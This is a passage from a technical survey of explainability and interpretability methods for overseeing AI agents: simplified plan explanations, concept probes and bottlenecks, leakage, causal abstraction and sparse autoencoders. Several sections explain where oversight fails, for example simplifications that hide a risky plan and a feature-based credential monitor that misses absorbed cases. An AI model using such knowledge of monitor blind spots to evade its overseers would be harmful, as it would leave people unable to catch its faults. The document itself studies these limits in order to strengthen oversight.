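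The user receives the criterion, the simplified model and a witness, which is extra evidence that the criterion holds. For the chef, the witness is an imagined run that fails at the mixing step. The system should also tell the user that the model is simplified.

Ideally, the program would choose whichever simple model a person could check fastest. Nobody can calculate that in advance, so the paper substitutes the time an automatic solver needs. Trying every combination of simplifications would take too long, so the paper uses stratified search, which begins with a model that contains only the facts in the goal and adds other facts until the criterion holds. Among the models with that number of facts, it keeps the one the solver solves fastest. It then tries determinization, decomposition and local approximation in turn, and keeps each only if the criterion still holds.

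On a set of elevator problems, the search took about 10 seconds, shrank the description by 90% and cut the solver's time from 58 seconds to 1 second. On an air-travel domain, the search took more than three hours. An investigator could wait that long for an explanation, but that is too slow for an overseer who may need to stop the system.

### The travel-planning study

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 participants online to find out which simplifications help people, with 30 participants for each of six versions of an explanation. Every participant read a dialogue in which a user asks why a journey can't take less than an hour. The answer described a model of the journey and gave one sample run. Participants then chose from five ways the traveler might save time, two of which were correct. The researchers paid a bonus to the two fastest people in a group who answered everything correctly.

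| Simplifications used | Length in characters | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,493 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 238 s |
| All but determinization | 1,805 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 281 s |
| All but local approximation | 2,274 | 24 of 27 (89%) | 370 s |
| All but decomposition | 2,429 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 249 s |
| All but state abstraction | 3,211 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 300 s |
| None | 4,596 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 394 s |

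The times cover only people who answered correctly. Among them, those with the fully simplified explanation were about 40% faster than those with the original model, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004).

The evidence that simplification improves accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes a drastic drop in correct answers, from 22 with full simplification to 18 with the original model, but the share of correct answers was slightly higher in the original-model group. These counts exclude people who failed a check question or ran out of time, three in the fully simplified group and nine in the original-model group. If the long text caused those failures, the exclusions hide some of its harm. Counting all 30 people in each group gives 73% correct with simplification and 60% without, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

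Length alone doesn't explain the times. The version without local approximation was almost a thousand characters shorter than the one without state abstraction, yet it took people 70 seconds longer. It contained actions irrelevant to the question, which readers presumably spent time ruling out. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to speed. It was highest, at 90%, among people who read the original model, compared with 85% for the fully simplified version.

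A classification experiment suggests that deleting details and merging them help in different ways. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, showed people two examples each of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, with explanations of how a set of rules classified them. The participants then classified new specimens without help. Deleting irrelevant details significantly reduced their answer times. Merging details, such as by replacing "water" and "mud" with "water or mud", significantly improved their accuracy. HELM only deletes facts, so if these results carry over to plans, it may save overseers time without making them more accurate.

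A detail counted as irrelevant in that experiment if it made no difference across a fixed set of cases, which included all the test specimens. In the paper's illustration, the rule about spiky leaves can be dropped because every flower in the set has them. By the same standard, a description of the parcel robot could leave out the battery if it was full in every case in the set.

### Policies without a symbolic model

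HELM and its successor both need a model written in facts, actions and requirements. A planner already has one, but a neural network that maps camera images to motor commands doesn't, so somebody must write the model or learn it, for example from a simulator.

Even with a good model, HELM's explanation describes the task rather than how the policy chose. If an overseer asks why the parcel robot didn't use the door, HELM's answer is that the door is locked, even for the version of the robot that responds only to the clock.

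The 2025 framework also assumes that the system's decisions are optimal, but a learned policy's decisions may not be. An overseer may ask why the parcel robot didn't charge before it took the ramp with a low battery. Charging first is the better choice, so no fact will make her alternative look worse, and the search should end without an explanation. That result is useful if the system reports it, because it means the overseer has found a fault.

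A symbolic model may also use words that the overseer doesn't know. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, therefore ask her for a list of familiar terms and rewrite the explanation around them. Their method uses an operation called forgetting, which removes a term by combining the rules that mention it. Suppose an explanation of the parcel robot consists of four statements:

- The robot has a parcel.
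- The door is locked.
- If the door is locked, route flag 2 is on.
- If the robot has a parcel and route flag 2 is on, it takes the ramp.

Forgetting "route flag 2" merges the last two statements into "if the robot has a parcel and the door is locked, it takes the ramp". Everything that followed from the original statements still follows, except claims about the flag. The program stops forgetting terms once the explanation is below a set length. Forgetting more could leave only a circular explanation, such as "it takes the ramp because it takes the ramp".

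Unlike HELM, the system doesn't have to infer the overseer's level from her foil. But the evidence that this improves understanding is weak. Vasileiou and Yeoh had 120 people rate explanations of a robot in which random Greek letters replaced some of the terms. People whose explanation used only letters they knew gave higher average ratings on every question. For "helped me understand", the averages were 3.9, 4.5 and 3.6 out of 5 for people who knew one, two and three letters, compared with 2.6 to 2.7 for the control groups. With three letters, the difference was significant on only three of the seven questions. The study didn't test whether anyone had understood the robot, and it is unsurprising that people gave lower ratings to explanations containing undefined symbols.

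Vasileiou and Yeoh also propose, as future work, a dialogue in which users point to part of an explanation and ask for more or less detail. That would be much closer to zooming than anything in these studies.

### Asking without a complete alternative

In its basic form, HELM requires the foil to be a full sequence of actions, which is hard to provide for someone who only has a feeling that the other truck would have been better. A later extension accepts partial plans. In Krarup and colleagues' planning work, the user gives only a constraint, such as "use the other truck". A planner fills in the rest, and the explanation compares the resulting plan with the original.

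The method runs in the opposite direction from HELM. Instead of adding details until the foil fails, it removes details until the foil does as well as the original plan. In one example, a truck has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first, which takes 25 minutes of driving. An unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first because the meat spoils after 21 minutes, and its route takes 35. If the meat didn't spoil, both trucks could take the shorter route, so spoilage explains the extra ten minutes. A score called convergence measures how much of the gap a detail accounts for:

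convergence = 1 − (gap after removing the detail) / (gap before)

Spoilage scores 1. A detail whose removal reduced the gap from ten minutes to four would score 0.6. A second score, perturbation, measures how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan. Ideally, perturbation is zero.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) collected 160 written explanations from 20 participants to learn whether people explain plans in this way. Of these explanations, 94% contained at least one detail that a program could remove from the problem, but almost any sensible reason would contain one. More informatively, 60% of the details cited accounted for the whole gap in quality between plans, while 18% accounted for none of it. Several participants blamed a slow satellite plan on the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument,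 although the satellite could do both while doing something else.

A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), uses these findings to guide the search toward the kinds of details people tend to cite. Because the program checks that removing a detail closes the gap, it can copy the form of human explanations without copying mistakes like the one about the satellite. It is unknown whether overseers would do better with this method than with HELM. According to Krarup and colleagues, user studies have tested several abstraction-based methods separately but have not compared them directly.

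### Problems nobody suspects

All these methods depend on the overseer asking a question. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) trace the need for explanation to a mismatch between a plan and what the user expected. If a dangerous plan looks normal, it matches what the overseer expects, so the overseer has no reason to ask.

HELM's mathematics suggests that this will happen often. Deleting a fact never makes a working plan fail or raises a plan's cost. An overseer whose only problem is missing facts will therefore see the agent's plan as at least as good as it is. She may think the agent is too cautious, but never too reckless. The newcomer asked about the rover's detour because it looked wasteful, but the parcel robot's trip over the ramp would give an overseer no such reason to ask.

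The 2025 simplifications can hide such a problem even from an overseer who does ask. Determinization would split the low-battery ramp trip into two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always stalls, and let the robot choose. This is a sound way to show that no policy could do better than some limit, but it removes the one-in-five risk that the overseer most needs to see.

One remedy is to have several people ask questions, since an engineer's foils can expose problems that a newcomer's would not. A program could also propose the foils. If it had an accurate model of the parcel robot's task, it could try every other first action in each of the sixteen states and report any that beat the policy's choice. It would find the robot's failure to charge, which nobody had thought to ask about. Large problems have too many states for this, so the program would have to choose which ones to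 check. It would also find nothing if the model left out the battery.

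## Describing a policy in the overseer's own concepts

An explanation can mention a low battery only if someone has put "battery low" in its vocabulary. HELM and related work start from a model whose facts already have names, but a network that steers by camera has no named facts. It turns pixels into thousands of numbers and acts on patterns in those numbers. Some of these patterns match a word, such as "locked". Others may match no word, such as a mixture of shadow, angle and distance that happened to predict an open door during training. An overseer's nearest word for that mixture might be "open", which would usually be right but would be wrong when the light changes.

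Researchers have two main ways to connect a policy to human concepts. They can train the policy as usual and then test whether its network contains a given concept, or they can build the network so that every decision passes through a layer of named concepts. Testing afterward doesn't affect the policy's performance, but it also doesn't guarantee that the policy uses the concept. Building the concepts in is supposed to guarantee this, but it requires many labels and may reduce the reward the policy earns.

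### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher records the activity g, a list of numbers, in states where a door is locked and states where it isn't. She then fits weights w so that the score w · g is high for locked doors and low for unlocked ones. If the probe works on new states, the network holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers call a concept vector.

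TCAV, a 2018 method for image classifiers, measures a concept's importance by how sensitive a prediction is to a small step along one of these vectors. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that this can miss concepts that matter only in combination. They also warn that the concepts people suggest may reflect their confirmation bias.

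A probe can also find information that the policy never uses. The parcel robot's sensors report the battery level, so its network may carry the reading through several layers, where a probe could recover it almost perfectly. An overseer who saw "battery low: detected" would reasonably conclude that the robot takes the battery into account, even though it doesn't. To test whether the policy uses a concept, the overseer can change the network's activity along the concept vector and see whether the behavior changes as the concept's meaning implies. Adding the "door locked" vector should send the robot to the ramp, while adding the "battery low" vector would not change its behavior.

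Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They wanted to know whether the network planned ahead even though it had no built-in model of the game. They chose two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never", and they determined the correct one by watching the rest of the game.

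The main probes were deliberately small, with 160 weights, and each read only the activity at its own square. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board. If those had done equally well, they would have been working out the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network, but the probes on the network's activity did far better. Their output, drawn on the board as arrows, usually forms connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows better predicted what it did later.

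Next, they tried to change the agent's plan. They prepared 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

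| Network layer | Agent's route: concept vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: concept vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results with the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the box result in layer 1 isn't very convincing. The layer 3 results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on these concepts. An overseer could therefore read a forecast of many moves at once, in terms familiar to anyone who knows the game. But the researchers had to guess the right concepts. This was easier because the network kept a separate patch of activity for each square, and nobody has an equally obvious set of units for a coding agent.

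### Answering a foil with learned concepts

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build only the part of a symbolic model needed to answer one question. The overseer supplies a list of concepts, and a program trains a classifier for each one using positive and negative examples. The task can remain a black box as long as the program can run a simulator of it from different states.

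The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the character has to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over a skull on the way, and the overseer asks why it doesn't just walk left. The simulator shows that walking left fails but doesn't show why. To find the reason, the program lists every concept that is absent at the moment of failure, such as "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". It then takes random walks from states in the agent's plan and the overseer's alternative to sample similar states. Whenever walking left succeeds in a sampled state, the program crosses off every listed concept that is absent there too. For example, a single successful step without the key proves that walking left doesn't require the key. If "no skull on the left" remains on the list, it becomes the explanation. If no concepts remain, the program reports that the concept list is incomplete.

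A foil may also work but cost more than the agent's plan. In a modified version of the game, the character can attack the skull, but attacking costs at least 500 when a skull is on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The program estimates this minimum from the lowest-cost attack among sampled states where the concept is true. It adds concepts until the foil's estimated minimum cost exceeds the plan's cost.

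Because classifiers make mistakes and samples are limited, the full method assigns each candidate a probability instead of crossing it off. Without classifier errors, a true precondition is detected every time the action works. An irrelevant concept that is true in a share p of all states is detected with probability p, assuming that successful states are typical in this respect. Each success in which the concept is detected therefore multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/p. Ten such successes multiply the odds by about 1,000 if p is 0.5, but by only 1.1 if p is 0.99.

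This is why the method assigned its lowest confidence, 51%, to a precondition that was true in most states. It still chose correctly, because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. It also found the right answer for the other Montezuma foils and for three variants of Sokoban. For the Sokoban tests, Sreedharan and colleagues took their vocabulary from students who had played the game and described what seemed relevant. For one variant, seven students produced 38 concepts, and the researchers used 32 of them.

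In the user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that included the missing precondition to a shorter message that only identified the failed action. For explanations of cost, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based version to a list of each step's cost. Another 60 students played a Sokoban variant with a switch, like the one in the HELM study. After each invalid action, they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map, which highlights important parts of the image. The researchers excluded 12 students who didn't report looking at the explanation. The remaining 23 who saw preconditions finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw saliency maps (p = 0.021).

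The highlighted area always included the switch, so both groups could see where the problem was, but only one group read an explanation of it. This is good evidence for words over highlighting, but the study, like the HELM study, tested players rather than overseers.

### Policies that act through named concepts

A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. One part, g, turns the state into concept values, and the other, f, turns those values into an action:

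π(s) = f(g(s))

Since f never receives the camera image, an overseer who reads the concept values should see all of f's input. She can also correct a wrong value and watch the action change. But g has to learn from labeled examples, and earlier training methods needed a label for every state the policy visited.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) cuts this number by a factor of 2,000 or more. It alternates between training g and training f, so the labels come from states that the current policy visits. It skips many neighboring frames because they are nearly identical, and collects labels where several trial versions of g give different outputs.

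| Task, played from images | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o as labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing (Atari) | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong (Atari) | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

With correct labels, LICORICE earned nearly 100% of the maximum reward on all five tasks. The maximum is the reward earned by a policy that received the correct concepts directly, so the percentage measures how much reward is lost by having few labels, not by acting through concepts. For the pole and Pong, that maximum is also the highest possible score, so acting through concepts lost no reward on those tasks.

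In the key-and-door task, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels earned 83% of the maximum reward although 31% of its concept values were wrong. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that an overseer can trust the concept display, which would be worrying even with a newer and better labeler. *CDE* (2025) treats unreliable labels as noisy hints during training, so that the policy doesn't act on them directly.

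For games, relations between objects are often more useful than single-object concepts such as "ball at height 40". *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes agents called SCoBots with two concept layers, one for objects and their properties and one for relations such as distance and speed. A decision tree then picks the action. On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better. The researchers helped by removing irrelevant concepts by hand, adding extra rewards in some games, and taking object positions almost without error from the game's memory. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), instead used components that learn without labels.

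The most useful result came from Pong. The decision tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent follows the ball, with a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. After the researchers removed the opponent from the concept list, the newly trained agent could play both versions. The original agent had the same fault as the parcel robot that responds to the clock instead of the lock, and the named concepts revealed it.

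It is less clear how much people gain from a concept layer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 people judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species photographed sparrows belonged to. They had help from a classifier, not a policy, and it was wrong on two of every ten items. Showing six concepts next to the classifier's answer raised accuracy from 81% to 83% for emails and from 79% to 82% for sparrows, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the emails that the classifier got wrong, where an overseer most needs to improve, accuracy rose from 55% to 68%.

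Other participants could also change the concept values, though about a third never did. On the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones, so they were better than chance at finding errors but missed most of them. Those who made at least one change reached 86% accuracy on the sparrows, significantly more than people who saw only the answer, though they may simply have been more motivated.

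### Coarse and fine concepts

Concepts can form levels too, such as obstacle, vehicle and reversing truck. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a loading yard and meets 1,000 obstacles, of which 600 are boxes and cones and 400 are vehicles. It steers around the boxes and cones, waits for 360 of the vehicles to pass, and backs away from the other 40, which are reversing trucks.

| Level | What the overseer reads | Encounters predicted correctly |
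|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Obstacle: steers around it | 600 |
| Middle | Vehicle: waits. Other obstacle: steers around it | 960 |
| Fine | Reversing truck: backs away. Other vehicle: waits. Other obstacle: steers around it | 1,000 |

Separating vehicles from other obstacles adds 36 percentage points of fidelity, while separating out reversing trucks adds only four more. Those four points may still matter most, because an overseer who expects the robot to wait behind a reversing truck might stop the robot just as it is backing out of the truck's way. She can divide "vehicle" into finer categories and keep the other obstacles grouped together, since the robot treats boxes and cones alike.

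Zooming works only if the levels agree. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with a consistency score:

consistency = 1 − (times the fine concept is active without its parent) / (times the fine concept is active)

If the robot's network reports "reversing truck" 50 times and fails to report "vehicle" in five of those cases, consistency is 90%. In those five cases, an overseer reading the middle level would see no vehicle reported. A model could score 100% by reporting every concept all the time, so the paper compares models that report similar numbers of concepts. The score also doesn't penalize the network for reporting a reversing truck only as a vehicle.

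*Digging Deeper* (2026) links the levels by calculating each sub-concept from the network's representation of its parent. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) chooses a broad category and then a narrower one, using different concepts at each step. In one example, the model classifies a bowling video as "Sports and Athletic Events" and then as "bowling", each with over 99% probability. Yet the second most important concept at the first step is "spherical ball kicked by player", a mistake that someone who read only the categories would miss.

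### Concept leakage

Even an accurate concept can carry hidden information. Imagine a parcel robot whose bottleneck has only one concept, "door locked", which g reports as a number between 0 and 1. The robot would earn more if it charged when the battery was low, but the battery isn't on the list. Training can get around this by producing the following values:

| Door | Battery | Reported value for "door locked" |
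|---|---|---|
| locked | full | 0.9 |
| locked | low | 0.8 |
| open | low | 0.2 |
| open | full | 0.1 |

Every value is correct when rounded to the nearest whole number. But the decimals also indicate whether the battery is low, so f can make the robot charge when it is. The overseer sees "locked" in both of the first two rows and cannot tell why the robot charges in only one of them.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this by comparing the reported concept ĉ with the true concept c:

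leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here y is the output, H(y) is the uncertainty about it in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. Suppose y is whether the robot charges, and it charges exactly when the battery is low. The battery is low half the time, and the door is locked half the time regardless of the battery. The door's true state then provides no information about charging, while its reported value provides the full bit. Leakage is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the concept is 100% accurate.

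A more direct test is to replace the reported values with the true ones, 0 or 1, and measure the change in performance. The robot would no longer have the information it needs to charge at the right time. In an experiment on images of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When given the true concepts, one model lost no task accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points because of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains the model on shuffled concept labels. These labels carry no information about the images, so if the model still performs better than chance, it must be leaking.

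Training the two parts separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents leakage, but the one-concept robot would then perform worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that confining a model to its concepts can reduce accuracy a lot, and that some designs are meant to let information bypass them. A bypass also makes a low leakage score misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest score, 0.0017, scored that low because it predicted from the image instead of from its concepts. An overseer therefore needs to know both that the concepts don't leak and that changing them changes the action.

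### Missing concepts

The one-concept robot leaks because its list is too short. Yeh and colleagues measure how much of a network's behavior a list of concepts can account for:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

The accuracy from the concepts alone is measured by passing only the concept scores to the network's later layers, through a small translator network trained for the purpose. A complete list of concepts scores 1 and a useless one scores 0, but a nearly complete list can also score 0. For example, suppose the output depends on whether an odd number of ten independent switches are on, each equally likely to be on or off. Someone who knows the positions of nine switches can only guess the output.

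For a policy, completeness can be measured using agreement with its actions in place of accuracy, but the score is still an average. For example, suppose a repaired robot charges when the door is locked and the battery is low. If only one run in 200 starts with both conditions, the concept "door locked" alone predicts the first action on 99.5% of runs. If chance agreement is one in three, completeness is 99%, even though a list containing only that concept can't express the charging rule.

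*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses a worst-case measure that would detect this. The measure is the largest difference in any action's value between two states with the same concept values. If the list omits the battery, that difference is 5.6 points for the ramp, however rare low batteries are. Abel and colleagues' bound on lost reward applies with this difference as ε.

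Their algorithm chooses a limited number of concepts from a larger list while trying to keep such differences small. In a pole-balancing task, the policy could score at most 38 points out of 100 with two concepts. With three, it could score up to 77 if the concepts were 95% accurate, but only 43 if they were 85% accurate. Because the algorithm works from sampled states, it can miss a difference that never appears in the sample. It also can't choose a concept that isn't on the list.

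Some of the missing concepts may have no name. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the internal activity of a network that plays Go on a small board into 64 unlabeled groups and trained a policy that receives only the group number. Playing random moves in group 16, which covered 15% of positions, cut the policy's win rate from 100% to 52%. Doing the same in the most common group, which covered 33% of positions, cut it only to 91%. An overseer can tell from these results that group 16 is important, but not what its positions have in common.

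## Levels of description inside the network

Playing random moves in group 16 showed that the Go network depends on those positions, but not how it computes a move from a position. A computation can also be described at different levels of detail. For a network that adds three numbers, "it adds them" is a coarse account, "it adds the first two, then the third" is a finer one, and the full list of weights is the finest. Anyone can check the coarse account by looking at the outputs, but the finer one is a claim about the inside of the network, so testing it requires changing something there.

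### Causal abstraction and a three-number sum

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables that each depend on others. An alignment gives every variable in the algorithm its own group of network units, along with a rule for translating the group's activity into the variable's value. It ignores any units left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching changes have matching effects:

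τ(N after change i) = A after change ω(i)

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, ω(i) is the algorithm's counterpart of change i, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every change that has a counterpart.

Any such alignment consists of dropping some variables, combining others, and merging values that needn't be kept apart. These steps can produce a series of levels. Geiger and colleagues give bubble sort as one example, an algorithm that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are out of order. Dropping the individual comparisons leaves the list as it stands after each pass, and merging the passes then leaves only the original list and the sorted one.

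The usual test is the interchange intervention. Suppose an analyst thinks that a network adds a, b and c by first computing a + b, and that she has found the units that hold this partial sum. She runs the network on a source input, 4, 6 and 9, and records those units. Then she runs it on a base input, 1, 2 and 3, and overwrites the same units with the recorded activity. In the algorithm, this replaces the partial sum 3 with 10, so the output should be 10 + 3 = 13. Other outputs would suggest that the units hold something else:

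| What the copied units hold | Output after the copy |
|---|---|
| a + b | 13 |
| a alone | 9 |
| b + c | 16 |
| The whole sum | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

A single match could be luck, so she repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output equals the algorithm's. If the network gives the predicted sum in 940 of 1,000 tests, the accuracy is 94%.

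The score needs a baseline. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, units that the network never uses will still score 6.7%, because that is how often the source and base have the same partial sum. Using the same input as source and base would only measure the network's ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues designed a small network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes and then compare the results. They confirmed in code that every possible copy had the predicted effect, including 531,441 that replaced both intermediate results at once. Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own units. Two units may store two numbers along tilted axes, so that neither unit holds either number by itself. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of a layer's activity that puts each variable on its own axis, and copies activity along that axis.

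### When the mapping does the work

The test becomes worthless if this search has too much freedom in choosing the mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that some activity in each layer can produce any given output. A flexible mapping can then, in effect, identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the copy, and produce activity that makes the network give that answer.

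A nonlinear mapping also works on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a nonlinear mapping, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress at the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. However, evidence is growing that networks store some information nonlinearly.

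Another reply is that a real discovery should carry over to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear mapping on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the issue to an old philosophical argument that a loose enough mapping lets almost any physical system count as running almost any program. They also use generalization and prediction to help decide which mappings to admit. This reply is more useful to an overseer because she can ask for the mapping's score on cases unlike those used to find it. She could also ask for the score on an untrained copy of the network. If that is just as high, the result reflects the mapping more than the training.

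*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead, because the search can join two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. For example, the parcel robot's network could carry a battery reading that it never uses. Suppose one unit is −3 for a full battery and 3 for a low one, another is −1 for an open door and 1 for a locked one, and the robot takes the ramp whenever the door unit is positive. An analyst takes two runs with the door open and copies activity along the diagonal between the two units, from the run with a low battery into the run with a full one. The copy adds 3 to each unit, so the door unit rises from −1 to 2 and the robot takes the ramp. The battery reading then appears to control the route, even though the network does not use it.

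Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Running the robot with a low battery and an open door would expose the one described above, because the robot would go through the door. A false variable that fits the network's ordinary behavior would be harder to catch. Probes for human-named concepts may be less prone to this problem, since the analyst fits the direction before seeing what changing it does.

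An overseer who knows the correct algorithm may still not know where to put a monitor. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires an alignment that ties each one to its own group of units.

### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary size

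Causal abstraction tests a guess about which algorithm the network uses. Few guesses are obvious for a language-model agent, so researchers also use methods that find parts of the computation first and name them afterward. Single neurons are poor candidates for these parts. Many respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity x as a combination of a few patterns from a long list:

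f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The encoder (the top line) gives each pattern a strength, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder (the bottom line) rebuilds the activity from the patterns that remain. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping few patterns active. Researchers call the patterns features and the whole list a dictionary. The largest dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) have 65,536 features, and one version uses an average of 40 for each token. These dictionaries describe activity inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024.

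The size of the dictionary sets the level of detail. In a model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features included a feature for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the general feature was no longer active on those names.

Larger dictionaries can lose general concepts in two ways. In feature splitting, separate features for commas, periods and question marks replace a general one such as "punctuation mark". In feature absorption, the general feature survives but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, as happened with the feature for female words. Both result from the pressure to use few active features. Describing "Lily" as "female word" plus "Lily" takes two active features, but one is enough if the "Lily" feature also includes what female words have in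 common.

A familiar label may cover less in a larger dictionary than in a smaller one. CAPS's levels avoid this problem because they are nested. The problem matters if an overseer relies on a coarse feature as an alarm. Suppose a monitor on a coding agent watches a "credentials" feature. If a "database password" feature has absorbed that case, the monitor will miss database passwords, even though the network still treats them as credentials.

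### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each smaller dictionary consists of the first m features of the full one and has to rebuild the activity without the rest:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α · (auxiliary term)

The sum runs over the dictionary sizes, which for Gemma were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The auxiliary term, a standard addition, helps keep features from falling out of use. If the "Lily" feature is number 20,000, the three smallest dictionaries have to reconstruct "Lily" without it. A hole in the "female word" feature would therefore increase the error in three of the five terms.

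The table compares this method with a standard sparse autoencoder, both with an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

Two percentage points of reconstruction seems a small loss in return for removing most of the holes. When more features were active, putting the Matryoshka reconstructions back into the language model harmed its predictions no more than putting back the standard ones did.

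However, the absorption and splitting figures come from a narrow test of features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is easy to define. They don't show whether a concept such as "credentials" would be equally free of holes. Bussmann and colleagues used a language model to judge how interpretable the features were, and left tests of the features' usefulness to people for future work.

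Nested dictionaries also don't form a tree. Their early features tend to be general, but the loss doesn't assign later features to particular early ones. *Digging Deeper* adds that link to an autoencoder by giving each general feature its own small dictionary, whose features contribute only when the general feature is active. If the general feature is wrongly inactive, those features are lost too. *SAE++* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, builds its hierarchy from the bottom up, with each new autoencoder grouping the features of the one below.

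Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Two auditors who each trained a dictionary on the same agent might therefore describe its computation in different terms.

### Attribution graphs

Features show what a network represents but not how it uses those representations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, connects features into attribution graphs, each of which traces one output back to the words in the prompt that led to it. The paper applies this method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024.

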